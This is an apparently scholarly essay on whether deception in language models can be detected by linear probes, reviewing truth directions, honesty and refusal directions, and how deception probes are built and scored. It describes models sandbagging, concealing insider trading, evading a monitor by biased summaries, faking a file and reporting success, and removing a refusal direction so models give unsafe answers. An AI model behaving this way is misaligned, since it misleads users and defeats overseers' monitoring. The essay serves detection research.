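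In the original experiments, using the direction along which the paired activations differed most gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find. Emmons (2023) argued from the same result that most of the accuracy came from the paired texts and that the consistency condition contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods made similar predictions, which supports Emmons's argument. But truth's prominence depends on the dataset, and researchers can't confirm that it is the most prominent feature without a way to check the answers.

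As a fallback, Burns had suggested in 2022 that if only a few features behave like truth, researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because the beliefs of political groups, famous people and followers of various superstitions are all useful for predicting internet text, and all could be as consistent as the model's own. They expected future methods with stricter consistency conditions to have the same problem.

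Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. But using labels brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They note that no well-defined procedure exists for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Labels are also hardest to obtain for systems that know things people don't.

### Truth directions that survive "not"

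In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to the negation problem by building simpler datasets. The statements followed fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and covered facts that the models had very likely learned. Other datasets covered Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, and some contained the same statements with "not" inserted.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model might store a statement's truth. They had a LLaMA-2 model label "The city of Toronto is in Canada" as true or false and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the same sentence with Chicago in place of Toronto and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. Swaps in three places affected the answer: the name of the city, the end of the sentence (including the full stop), and the point where the model was about to answer. They thought that the model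 might summarise whether the whole statement was true at the end of the sentence.

At that point, true and false statements separated clearly along a line within each dataset, but the direction from false to true sometimes differed between datasets. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up.

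Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents a second feature besides truth, such as whether two things are closely associated. Association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China", which is true and links two closely associated places. It goes against truth in "Beijing is not in France", which is true although the two places are not closely associated. We can write each direction as a pair of numbers, with truth first and association second. If both features are equally strong, true and false statements separate along (1, 1) when they are ordinary and along (1, −1) when they are negated, and these directions are at right angles. Adding the two gives (2, 0), where association cancels out. This explains why training on statements together with their opposites can give a better truth direction. Such training did make the probes more accurate on other datasets.

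In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary, so they had probably learned something that wasn't specific to numbers. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text rather than true text. Likely text is often true, but "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", and it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on datasets where likely text is often false.

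Finally, they tried to change the model's judgement by adding a truth direction to its activations for false Spanish translations, and measured how far it moved towards labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did real true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction calculated as a difference of averages, using statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how strongly its direction affected the model's answer.

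A direction for likely text scored 0.70 in the same test, even though probes for likely text were bad at classifying truth in general. This may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated for these translations. Still, the result means that changing the model's answer isn't enough to show that a direction represents truth.

The transfer, likelihood and intervention tests provide much better evidence for a linear representation of truth than CCS did, but they concern a narrow kind of truth. Marks and Tegmark studied only the LLaMA-2 family and could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also explicitly excluded deception, including insincere opinions such as "I like that plan". The researchers wrote the statements, so the model had no occasion to lie.

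### From truth to honesty

*Representation Engineering*, released the same month, also addressed honesty. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids saying false things, from an honest one, which says what it believes. They also distinguish *concepts*, such as truthfulness, from *functions*, which are processes such as lying or seeking power.

For a concept, they show the model a series of texts and ask how much of that concept each contains. For a function, they give the model one prompt that requires it to carry out the function and another that does not, and record activations throughout the reply. In both cases, they take differences between activations and find the direction along which these differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The direction then serves as a detector and can also steer the model.

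Zou and colleagues measured truthfulness mainly with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual scoring method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model got 29.9% right that way. Reading a truthfulness direction instead gave up to 69.8%. They concluded that the low score was largely due to dishonesty, since the model had access to better answers than it gave.

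Two things weaken that conclusion. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, it scored 59.2%, so about three-quarters of the gain didn't require reading activations. A model can also rate a popular myth as likely text without trying to mislead anyone. The result does suggest that the model's first answer leaves out some of what it can work out, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the model lies.

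They also built a lie detector from a direction for honesty. On another chat model, the detector showed more dishonest activity when the model denied killing someone than when it admitted copying homework. In a longer scenario, a student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report the grade. The model first says it would report the D−. Asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it says it would claim a B+. These demonstrations show what a detector could do, but so few examples can't establish how often it would raise a false alarm.

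With CCS, a lie would show up as a mismatch between a reading of truth and the model's words. Zou and colleagues instead used the honesty direction to look for signs of the lying itself. This could work even when nobody can say which statement the model should have made, and it might also detect statements that are true but misleading. Unlike the earlier plan, however, it requires dishonesty to have its own representation. By 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues were using linear probes to detect strategic deception.

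### What the circuits programme contributed

Very little of this depended on the circuits programme. Burns and colleagues compared one of their methods to a 2016 study of gender in word vectors by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and cited none of the circuits papers. Researchers had found directions for concepts in image models by 2018, two years before *Zoom In*. Zou and colleagues presented their approach as an alternative to circuits. They argued that researchers are unlikely ever to explain networks fully in terms of circuits, partly because some networks keep working when an entire layer is removed.

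Reference lists are an imperfect record of influence because people also share ideas in conversation, but deception probes would probably exist in much the same form without the circuits programme. Earlier work on word vectors and probes supplied the method, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge gave researchers a reason to apply it to truth. The circuits programme contributed a more ambitious use for directions, which was to list every feature in a model so that one could say it will never lie. The successes of probes are not progress on that plan, since a probe finds one direction and leaves the rest of the network unexplained.

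Marks and Tegmark used the idea of interference from *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why logistic regression can miss the truth direction. If another feature overlaps with truth, the regression tilts its direction to avoid the overlap, which helps it classify the training examples but moves it away from the truth direction. Farquhar and colleagues cited the same paper when they argued that a model has room for many features that resemble knowledge.

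Olah's warning about the "dog detector" may be the most valuable contribution. A probe can appear to detect dogs in a layer that represents only snouts, fur and eyes. He argued more broadly that a network contains so much computation correlated with any plausible hypothesis that a researcher who starts from the hypothesis will easily find support for it. Similarly, close association predicts truth very well in the statements about cities, but it stops doing so when "not" is added.

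A detector that responds to snouts, fur and eyes is a good detector of dogs as long as those parts and dogs keep appearing together. A probe could likewise detect lies through features that accompany them, but researchers can't assume those features will always be present, because a model might deceive people in situations that look nothing like the training examples. Marks and Tegmark could remove association from their truth direction because they had thought of it and could write sentences that separated it from truth. Doing the same for deception requires researchers to guess which accompanying features a probe might be detecting instead.

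Olah's remedy was to check such claims against circuits, which researchers can verify in detail. This has not yet worked for honesty. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, used the method of Zou and colleagues to find a dishonesty direction in Mistral-7B. Adding it at a single layer made the model give dishonest advice in response to all 20 of their test questions. They then tried to explain this effect with the standard tools of circuit research. They ruled out two simple explanations, that the direction just made dishonest-sounding words more likely and that adding it only at the start of a reply was enough to keep the model dishonest. But they concluded that the existing tools were not enough to explain how the direction worked.

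Researchers therefore still rely mostly on testing whether a probe works on different data, and some recent probes fail that test badly. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers and found directions that separated the two almost perfectly. On paraphrases of the same questions, the separation fell to near chance.

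## Whether deceiving must correspond to a single variable

A model can represent everything that makes a statement a lie without representing that the statement is a lie. Suppose one layer of the purchasing agent stores two numbers. The first, b, is 1 if the model represents supplier B as the cheapest and 0 if it doesn't. The second, s, is 1 if the report is going to name B as the cheapest and 0 if it is going to deny this. The agent lies when b and s differ. A linear probe at this layer scores each case as w₁b + w₂s:

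| Report | b | s | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ |
| Lie | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| Lie | 0 | 1 | w₂ |

The scores for the two honest reports add up to w₁ + w₂, as do the scores for the two lies, so no choice of weights can put both lies above a threshold and both honest reports below it. The next layer could compute the mismatch, for instance as (b − s)², and store the result along a separate direction, but training encourages this only if a later step uses the result. Zou and colleagues' honesty direction requires the model to have computed the mismatch, or something that reliably goes with it, but Burns and colleagues' plan does not.

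### Why a direction is plausible

A later step might well use a variable that records a lie, because a model that has lied may need to keep its next answers consistent with the lie.

The way networks compute also favours storing such a variable along a direction. Apart from a rescaling step, each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation. For example, a simple neuron computes max(0, w·a + c), where a is the activation, w is the neuron's list of weights and c is a constant. This neuron switches on or off only when w·a changes, so w is a direction that affects the model's computation, whether or not anyone can interpret it. If one threshold of this kind determined whether the model deceives, w would be the deception direction.

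This argument applies only where a model makes a decision at a single threshold. A layer can combine information without making a decision, and that information may span several dimensions. A decision can also depend on many neurons together, and then the boundary between deceiving and not deceiving may be curved.

The best-known decision with a readable direction is refusal. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), subtracted a chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then removed the resulting direction from the model's activations at every layer and token:

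$$x' = x - (x\cdot \hat r)\,\hat r,$$

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The new activation x′ always scores zero along r̂. Without this change, the chat models they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With it, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues therefore call it both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They had first tried to trace a circuit for refusal and learned little from the rough outline they found, so researchers can find a working direction without understanding the mechanism behind it.

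Later work found that different kinds of refusal have different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details.

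When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals mostly disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of vague or impossible requests. So the safety direction is not necessary for every kind of refusal.

Refusal also differs from deception because "refusing" describes a decision that is visible in the reply, while "deceiving" mostly describes the reasons for a decision. The agent that writes "B is the cheapest" chooses the same words whether it is honest, mistaken or lying. Even for refusal, a model can represent the reason separately from the decision. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Some prompts designed to defeat safety training stop the model from refusing while its activations still mark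 the request as harmful. A detector for deception has to read something more like the harmfulness direction, and the success of the refusal direction doesn't guarantee that every such reason has a direction.

### Knowledge without a variable

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that researchers were assuming more than their evidence supported. He accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis but points out that a long list of linear features doesn't establish the strong one. Researchers mostly find directions because they search for them, and can then easily treat directions as typical of everything a network does.

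Finding a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't prove that the model uses it as a unit either. Smith imagines a model that represents colour and shape separately, with three possible values for each. A large enough autoencoder might learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape, although the model uses only six values. An autoencoder could likewise learn a direction for "a false price given to someone who hasn't seen the quotes" even if the model represents the price and the listener separately.

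Smith's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways a system can have knowledge. An *explicit* representation is a part of the system that stands for the thing known, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. With *tacit* representation, the system behaves as though it had the knowledge, but no part of it stands for that knowledge. Dennett argued that some knowledge must be tacit. A chess player may picture the board in her mind, but she still has to work out how a knight can move on the pictured board. If that always required consulting another inner representation, the process would never end, so at some point she must be able to do it without consulting one.

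Smith applies this to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result. In some sense the program "knows" that A is better, but this knowledge comes from the whole search and isn't stored anywhere in the program before the search runs. Smith grants that some variable must eventually record the choice of A, but that variable records only the decision, and the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere.

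A language model could mislead someone in a similar way. The purchasing agent might compare several possible reports by how often each leads the manager to buy from B, and choose one with a false price. A monitor could detect which report the agent chose, but anyone could learn the same thing by reading the report once it was written. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He uses chess because it shows clearly that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store explicitly. Bacteria are another of his examples. They pursue reproductive success very effectively through many separate behaviours without representing that goal anywhere.

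One case that Smith and colleagues discuss comes closer to deception. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely because the training task was so narrow. They also warn that planned deceit and such habits may have little in common internally, so a perfect detector for one could miss the other.

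In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks the regress argument probably always ruled out versions in which every feature has a meaning people can understand. The argument is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the model understands the feature. He considers a version without the claim about meaning easier to defend, though he doubts that one too.

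The regress argument shows that explicit representation can't account for everything a model knows, but it doesn't establish which knowledge is tacit. A chess player doesn't need to state to herself how knights move, yet she may think explicitly that her opponent hasn't noticed a threat. Deceiving someone could rely on tacit knowledge or on an explicit thought.

### From mental states to mechanisms

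In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Angelou and Smith distinguish two levels at which people describe a model. The *intentional* level uses mental terms such as belief and desire, and the *algorithmic* level describes how the model computes its output. Strategic deception belongs to the intentional level, because it depends on what the model believes about its own actions and about other people's thoughts. Directions and circuits belong to the algorithmic level. Angelou and Smith doubt that even much better descriptions of algorithms would produce a reliable deception detector unless researchers also learned how the two levels are related.

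The most convenient relation would be a *simple correspondence*, in which one algorithmic variable matches one mental state. For refusal, a researcher can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a reading along one direction. Angelou and Smith describe three alternatives:

- **Composition.** The state consists of simpler states, which may in turn consist of simpler ones still. Only the simplest have variables of their own.
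- **Redundancy.** The model implements the same state in several overlapping ways. It might retrieve one fact by different routes depending on how someone phrases the question.
- **Irreducible complexity.** No description much shorter than the system itself predicts what it will do, so researchers can only run it and watch.

These alternatives would cause different problems for a detector. With redundancy, a probe could work well on familiar examples and fail when the model takes another route. Researchers could look for the other routes, but they might not know whether they had found them all. With irreducible complexity, there might be nothing to find in individual variables. Angelou and Smith compare this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these parts are organised,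 and deceiving might similarly be a matter of how a model's parts work together.

Irreducible systems can still have patterns that are easy to describe. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a small shape called a glider travels steadily across the grid. The cells that make up the glider keep changing, so it can't be identified with any single cell, but an observer who sees enough of the grid can recognise it. Similarly, even if deceiving has no variable of its own, a detector that uses many layers and tokens together might recognise it. A detector that uses a fixed direction at one layer would probably miss it.

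In their own proposal, Angelou and Smith divide strategic deception into five component capabilities. The model needs a picture of the world, possibly inaccurate, that includes what other people think. It must also be able to model itself, model the user, and pursue an aim over time. If someone monitors its written reasoning, it must also be able to reason without leaving traces there. Researchers could study these capabilities separately. Models use most of them in ordinary work, so researchers could collect plenty of examples without waiting for a model to scheme.

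That last advantage also limits what we can learn from the readings. An honest purchasing agent has to model the manager to write a clear report and pursue a goal over many steps to finish the job, so detecting these capabilities wouldn't distinguish it from a deceptive agent. A deceptive agent would differ in how it combines them, for instance by using its model of the manager to choose which falsehood to tell. Relying on several readings would also increase the chance of error, since if a detector needed five independent readings to be correct and each was correct 95% of the time, all five would be correct only about 77% of the time.

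### Deceit made of innocent steps

The problem is harder if the steps that make up deception combine in a way nobody has seen before. The alignment researcher Nate Soares described this problem in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), responding to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think developers could simply train a model not to deceive.

Soares imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a laboratory run by people. Training has taught it to shut down any thought about deceiving its operators. The AI notices that very long instructions cause delays. The delays happen because the operators stop to review the instructions. Its training keeps it from thinking about avoiding the review, but it can still treat the delays as an obstacle, as it would a shortage of materials.

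When its attempts to analyse the delays keep failing, the AI uses a general technique for difficult problems. It represents the situation as an abstract network, parts of which stand for the operators and how carefully each one checks the AI's work. It then searches the network and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. The AI has found a way around its operators without having any thought that its training would block.

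Soares attributes deception to facts about the world as well as to the AI. If deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its aims, an AI that is good at noticing useful facts will tend to find some way to benefit from this one. Developers can train it to avoid obvious thoughts of deceit with little loss of capability, but training it to stop looking at problems from new angles would make it much less capable. A detector that responded to all abstract reasoning of this kind would also go off when the AI planned a delivery route or played a strategy game.

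If he is right, a deception direction might work well in today's models and still miss deceit in more capable ones. Good results on the simpler models would be weak evidence against that later failure, because the general techniques behind it might not have developed yet. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* draws the related conclusion that developers can't make a model safe just by keeping it out of a forbidden region of its internal space, especially when they can't define the region well. If a model's own goals included not deceiving people, it could watch for indirect forms of deceit itself, and its success would depend on how well it could notice them.

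Soares calls his story unlikely and expects real systems to fail in other ways. Mark Xu, then at the Alignment Research Center, asked why an AI that couldn't think about deceit directly would resort to an abstract network instead of something far more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question and didn't claim to have settled it. It's also unclear whether the AI in the story deceives anyone. It avoids a careful review, but it may not be trying to make the operators believe anything false, which the definition of strategic deception requires. If it did try to mislead them, its computation would have to depend somehow on what they believe, and a monitor might be able to detect that. The story is therefore a stronger argument that an AI could evade oversight without a readable variable than that it could strategically deceive without one, though evading oversight may be just as bad for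 safety.

### How much of this a probe needs

One commenter on the 2025 post thought that Angelou and Smith had overstated their case. Interpretability tools can already sometimes detect a model asserting something that its internal representations contradict. Even for a complicated state, finding the half of the network that implements it would be better than examining all of it. The commenter also hoped that something like a single deception direction might exist, which could give researchers more time even if it stopped working on more sophisticated systems.

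In his replies, Smith accepted that some mental states may correspond to simple variables, but he objected to plans that depend on every important state doing so. He had similar doubts about comparing a model's claims with facts stored inside it. This might work for a fixed fact, such as which country Paris is in, but it seems much harder for a judgement such as "this safeguard is adequate", which the model may never have stored as a fact. A model could also mislead people by telling them what they want to hear without representing whether it is true, in which case there would be no contradiction to find. Angelou added that even if every relevant state has a readable variable, researchers may not find those variables before models can carry out a deceptive plan.

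Smith and Angelou had been thinking mainly of detectors built on an understanding of the model's mechanisms. Smith conceded that he wasn't sure that training a probe on labelled examples of a particular bad behaviour requires solving the general problem. Such a probe could work even if deceiving is a combination of simpler states, as long as the combination produces a consistent pattern in the activations.

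Deception probes could therefore still be useful, but the philosophical arguments show that we can't assume in advance that a deception variable must exist. They also weaken any claim that a model is honest because a probe detects no deception. Smith thinks explicit representations may be enough to find examples of worrying behaviour, but he doubts they can support a guarantee that a model has none.

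## How a deception probe is built and scored

Researchers can test whether deception leaves a consistent pattern in the activations without first defining deception. They train a probe on examples they have labelled, then test whether it works on cases unlike those examples. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Later researchers have followed their procedure closely.

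### Collecting examples

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried two training sets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, as Zou and colleagues had done, and the other consists of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the probe from the contrasting instructions, using 306 pairs. In one of their versions of a pair, the user tells the model either that its role is to provide accurate information or that its role is to provide false information. Both times, the reply is that the world's largest mammal is the blue whale. This reply comes from the dataset, not the model, and the researchers record the model's activations as it processes the words.

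Because the reply is the same in both halves of the pair, the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction changed in the activations and can't succeed by learning which words liars use. But the reply is also true, and nobody is deceived. The method therefore assumes that telling the model to say false things puts it in a state similar to the one it would be in when deceiving someone for its own reasons.

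The researcher must also choose which layer and tokens to read. For Llama, Casademunt and colleagues read the activations after layer 22, at every token of the reply. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses only the last token, on the grounds that the model has fully committed to being honest or deceptive by then. Researchers often try many layers and keep the one that scores best. They need to make that choice on examples kept out of the final test, because the best layer's score on the examples used to pick it will be too high.

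### Fitting the direction and setting the threshold

Some entries of an activation vary much more than others, so the researcher first rescales each entry to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. Call the rescaled activation z, and let the label y be +1 for deceptive examples and −1 for honest ones. Regularised logistic regression then chooses the weights w and a constant b that minimise

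$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is small when deceptive examples score well above zero and honest ones well below. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without it, a probe that already separates the training examples could always reduce its loss by doubling w and b, so the weights would keep growing. For a deceptive example that scores 1, doubling would cut the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Casademunt and colleagues set λ to 10. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation. The probe is fitted on two-thirds of the training data and scored on the remaining third, and this is repeated until each third has been used for scoring.

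The probe gives every token a score, and the researcher has to combine these into one score for the reply. A common choice is the average:

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot z_t+b).$$

Averaging token scores can dilute a short lie. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a 40-token report in which the five tokens that give a false price score 8 and the rest score 0. The average is only 1. Taking the highest token score instead would give 8, but then one token that scores high by chance is enough to flag an honest reply, and long replies have more tokens that might do so.

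To set the threshold, the researcher runs the probe on replies from harmless chats and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. In their reproduction, Casademunt and colleagues used 1,000 replies to requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. About ten of those replies lie above the threshold, so a few unusual ones can move it noticeably.

### Testing on unlike situations

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such simple material would work when Llama deceived someone in a more realistic setting. In one test, the model concealed insider trading in a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues devised in 2023. In another, based on work by Benton and colleagues, it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, a behavior called *sandbagging*.

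The probe separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. This is strong evidence that something in Llama's activations correlates with deception in settings quite different from the training examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called such probes promising for future monitoring, but judged their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

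The reproduction by Casademunt and colleagues gives some idea of how much the results vary. They tested the Llama probe on roleplaying scenarios, then used the same method on two Chinese models from the Qwen3 family. For Qwen, they tried ten wordings of the instructions at every layer and kept the best combination of wording and layer.

| Model | Test | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives on ordinary chat |
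| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Roleplaying | 0.963 | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Roleplaying | 0.791 | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Common misconceptions | 0.606 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Censored political topics | 0.553 | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Roleplaying | 0.817 | 90.1% |

Casademunt and colleagues say their Llama result matches the original. The AUROC is within the published range, but 86.7% is below the 95–99% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report. The Qwen results are much weaker, even though choosing the best of many combinations on these same tests should have inflated the scores.

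The two columns of results can disagree because the AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest replies in the same test, while the last column compares them with ordinary chat. On censored topics, the Qwen3-32B probe caught half of the false answers but barely ranked them above true answers to similar questions, so it must have given many true answers high scores too. On a larger set of political questions, it flagged 85.7% of untruthful answers and 43.0% of truthful ones. A threshold that produces few false alarms on ordinary chat may produce many on the subjects where people most want to check for lies.

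Asking Qwen3-32B to judge its own answers, presented as if another model had written them, worked better. The model flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and only 8.3% of the truthful ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe and this method were about equally accurate overall, and the probe needed less computation.

### Why a perfect fit shows little

All the results above come from data outside the training set. Success on the training set would mean very little, because an activation contains so many numbers that a probe can fit almost any labels.

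Suppose each activation has d numbers, and the researcher wants a score of exactly +1 for every example labelled deceptive and −1 for every example labelled honest. Each example gives one equation:

$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,d+1.$$

These equations have d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. If the d + 1 points are in general position, the equations have a solution for any set of labels. In a plane, general position means that the three points do not lie on one line; in three dimensions, that the four points do not lie in one plane, and so on. A straight line can therefore separate the corners of a triangle however they are labelled. With four points in a plane, some labelling always fails, as it did for the two honest reports and two lies about supplier B.

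An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 8,193 points in general position, even if their labels are random. The 306 training pairs fall below that limit. They contain 612 replies, or about 6,000 activations if each reply contributes ten tokens. Even with 16,386 points, twice the limit, a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labellings.

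Perfect fits are also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to six datasets, including sarcastic and hateful text, at 28 layers each. The classifiers made no errors on the training data in 152 of the 168 cases. The count is approximate because the fitting procedure did not always converge.

Regularisation makes it harder for a probe to fit arbitrary labels, and testing on new examples shows whether what it learned carries over. Good results on new examples can still mislead if the probe has memorised something that recurs in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict a random tag for each word, which stayed the same wherever the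 word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which tag went with which word.

A linear probe identified the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call this difference of 26.0 points the probe's *selectivity*. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its accuracy on the real task was no better evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on the random tags, which have no linguistic content. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective.

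A control for a deception probe has to assign its random labels to something that recurs across replies, such as the topic. For example, all replies about whales might be labelled "deceptive" and all replies about rivers "honest", in both the training and the test data. If a probe did as well on these labels as on the real ones, it might be recognising topics in both cases. Labelling each reply separately at random would make the comparison uninformative, because no probe could beat chance on new replies.

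Selectivity is not a perfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. Their control task always gives a word the same tag, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best strategy for the control is therefore simply memorising each word's tag, which makes it rather different from the task it is meant to check.

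It also helps to compare a probe with a classifier given only the text. If that classifier can tell honest from deceptive replies by counting words, the probe's success doesn't show that the activations add anything. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* includes this baseline. On the smallest model tested, which has 1 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 and beat the word-counting classifier by 0.442, so word choice alone can't explain the probe's success on that dataset.

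### When deception is rare

The practical meaning of a 1% false positive rate depends on how often the model deceives people. Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe performs as well as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report.

| | Responses | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive | 100 | 95–99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

The probe finds nearly all the deceptive responses, but only about 1% of its flags are correct. More generally, if a fraction π of responses are deceptive, and the probe catches a fraction r of those and flags a fraction f of the honest ones, then

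$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

With a false positive rate of about 1%, about half of the flags would be correct if one response in a hundred were deceptive. If only one in ten thousand were deceptive, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct. A test on 1,000 harmless replies is too small to confirm a rate that low, because it would probably produce no false alarms. Researchers would need about 30,000 harmless replies without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.01%.

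A probe with these numbers could still be useful as a first filter. It reduces a million responses to about 10,000, among which deception is roughly a hundred times as common. A slower and more expensive check could then examine those. If that check also caught 95% of deceptive responses and flagged 1% of honest ones, about 100 false alarms and 90 real cases would remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both might wrongly flag an honest reply that includes dialogue for a fictional swindler.

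The calculation also assumes that honest responses in real use resemble the chat responses used to set the threshold. If real use includes many replies like Qwen3-32B's truthful political answers, there could be many more false alarms.

### A high AUROC with few lies caught

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes on agents that do everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications. They built 477 tasks that put the agent under some pressure, such as a message from an authority or a corrupted file, but always left it an honest way to respond. In one task, the agent has to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label is unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another, which scored higher for task completion, wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label.

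A language model judged each report against the record of what the agent had seen and done. A report counted as deceptive if it misled the user about the task, even without evidence that the agent intended to deceive. Among nine models, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to recognise three kinds of misleading report. The best results were for *falsification*, an explicit false claim that the record contradicts. On runs by Gemini models, the probe's AUROC was 0.979, well within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found. But there were only 37 falsified runs, and the number it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

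| False positive rate | Falsified runs caught | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 | 100% |

The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one, usually a strict one. If two of 100 honest replies score higher than every lie and the other 98 score lower, the AUROC is 0.98. At a false positive rate of 2% the detector catches every lie, but at 1% it catches none, because the threshold has to be above the score of one of those two honest replies, and therefore above every lie.

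The false positive rates in *AgentDecept* are also less strict than they look. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn but successes per run, and a run in their benchmark averages 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs of that length, and a rate of 1% would flag about 15%. False alarms probably cluster within runs, which would make the true figures lower than these but still higher than the per-turn rates.

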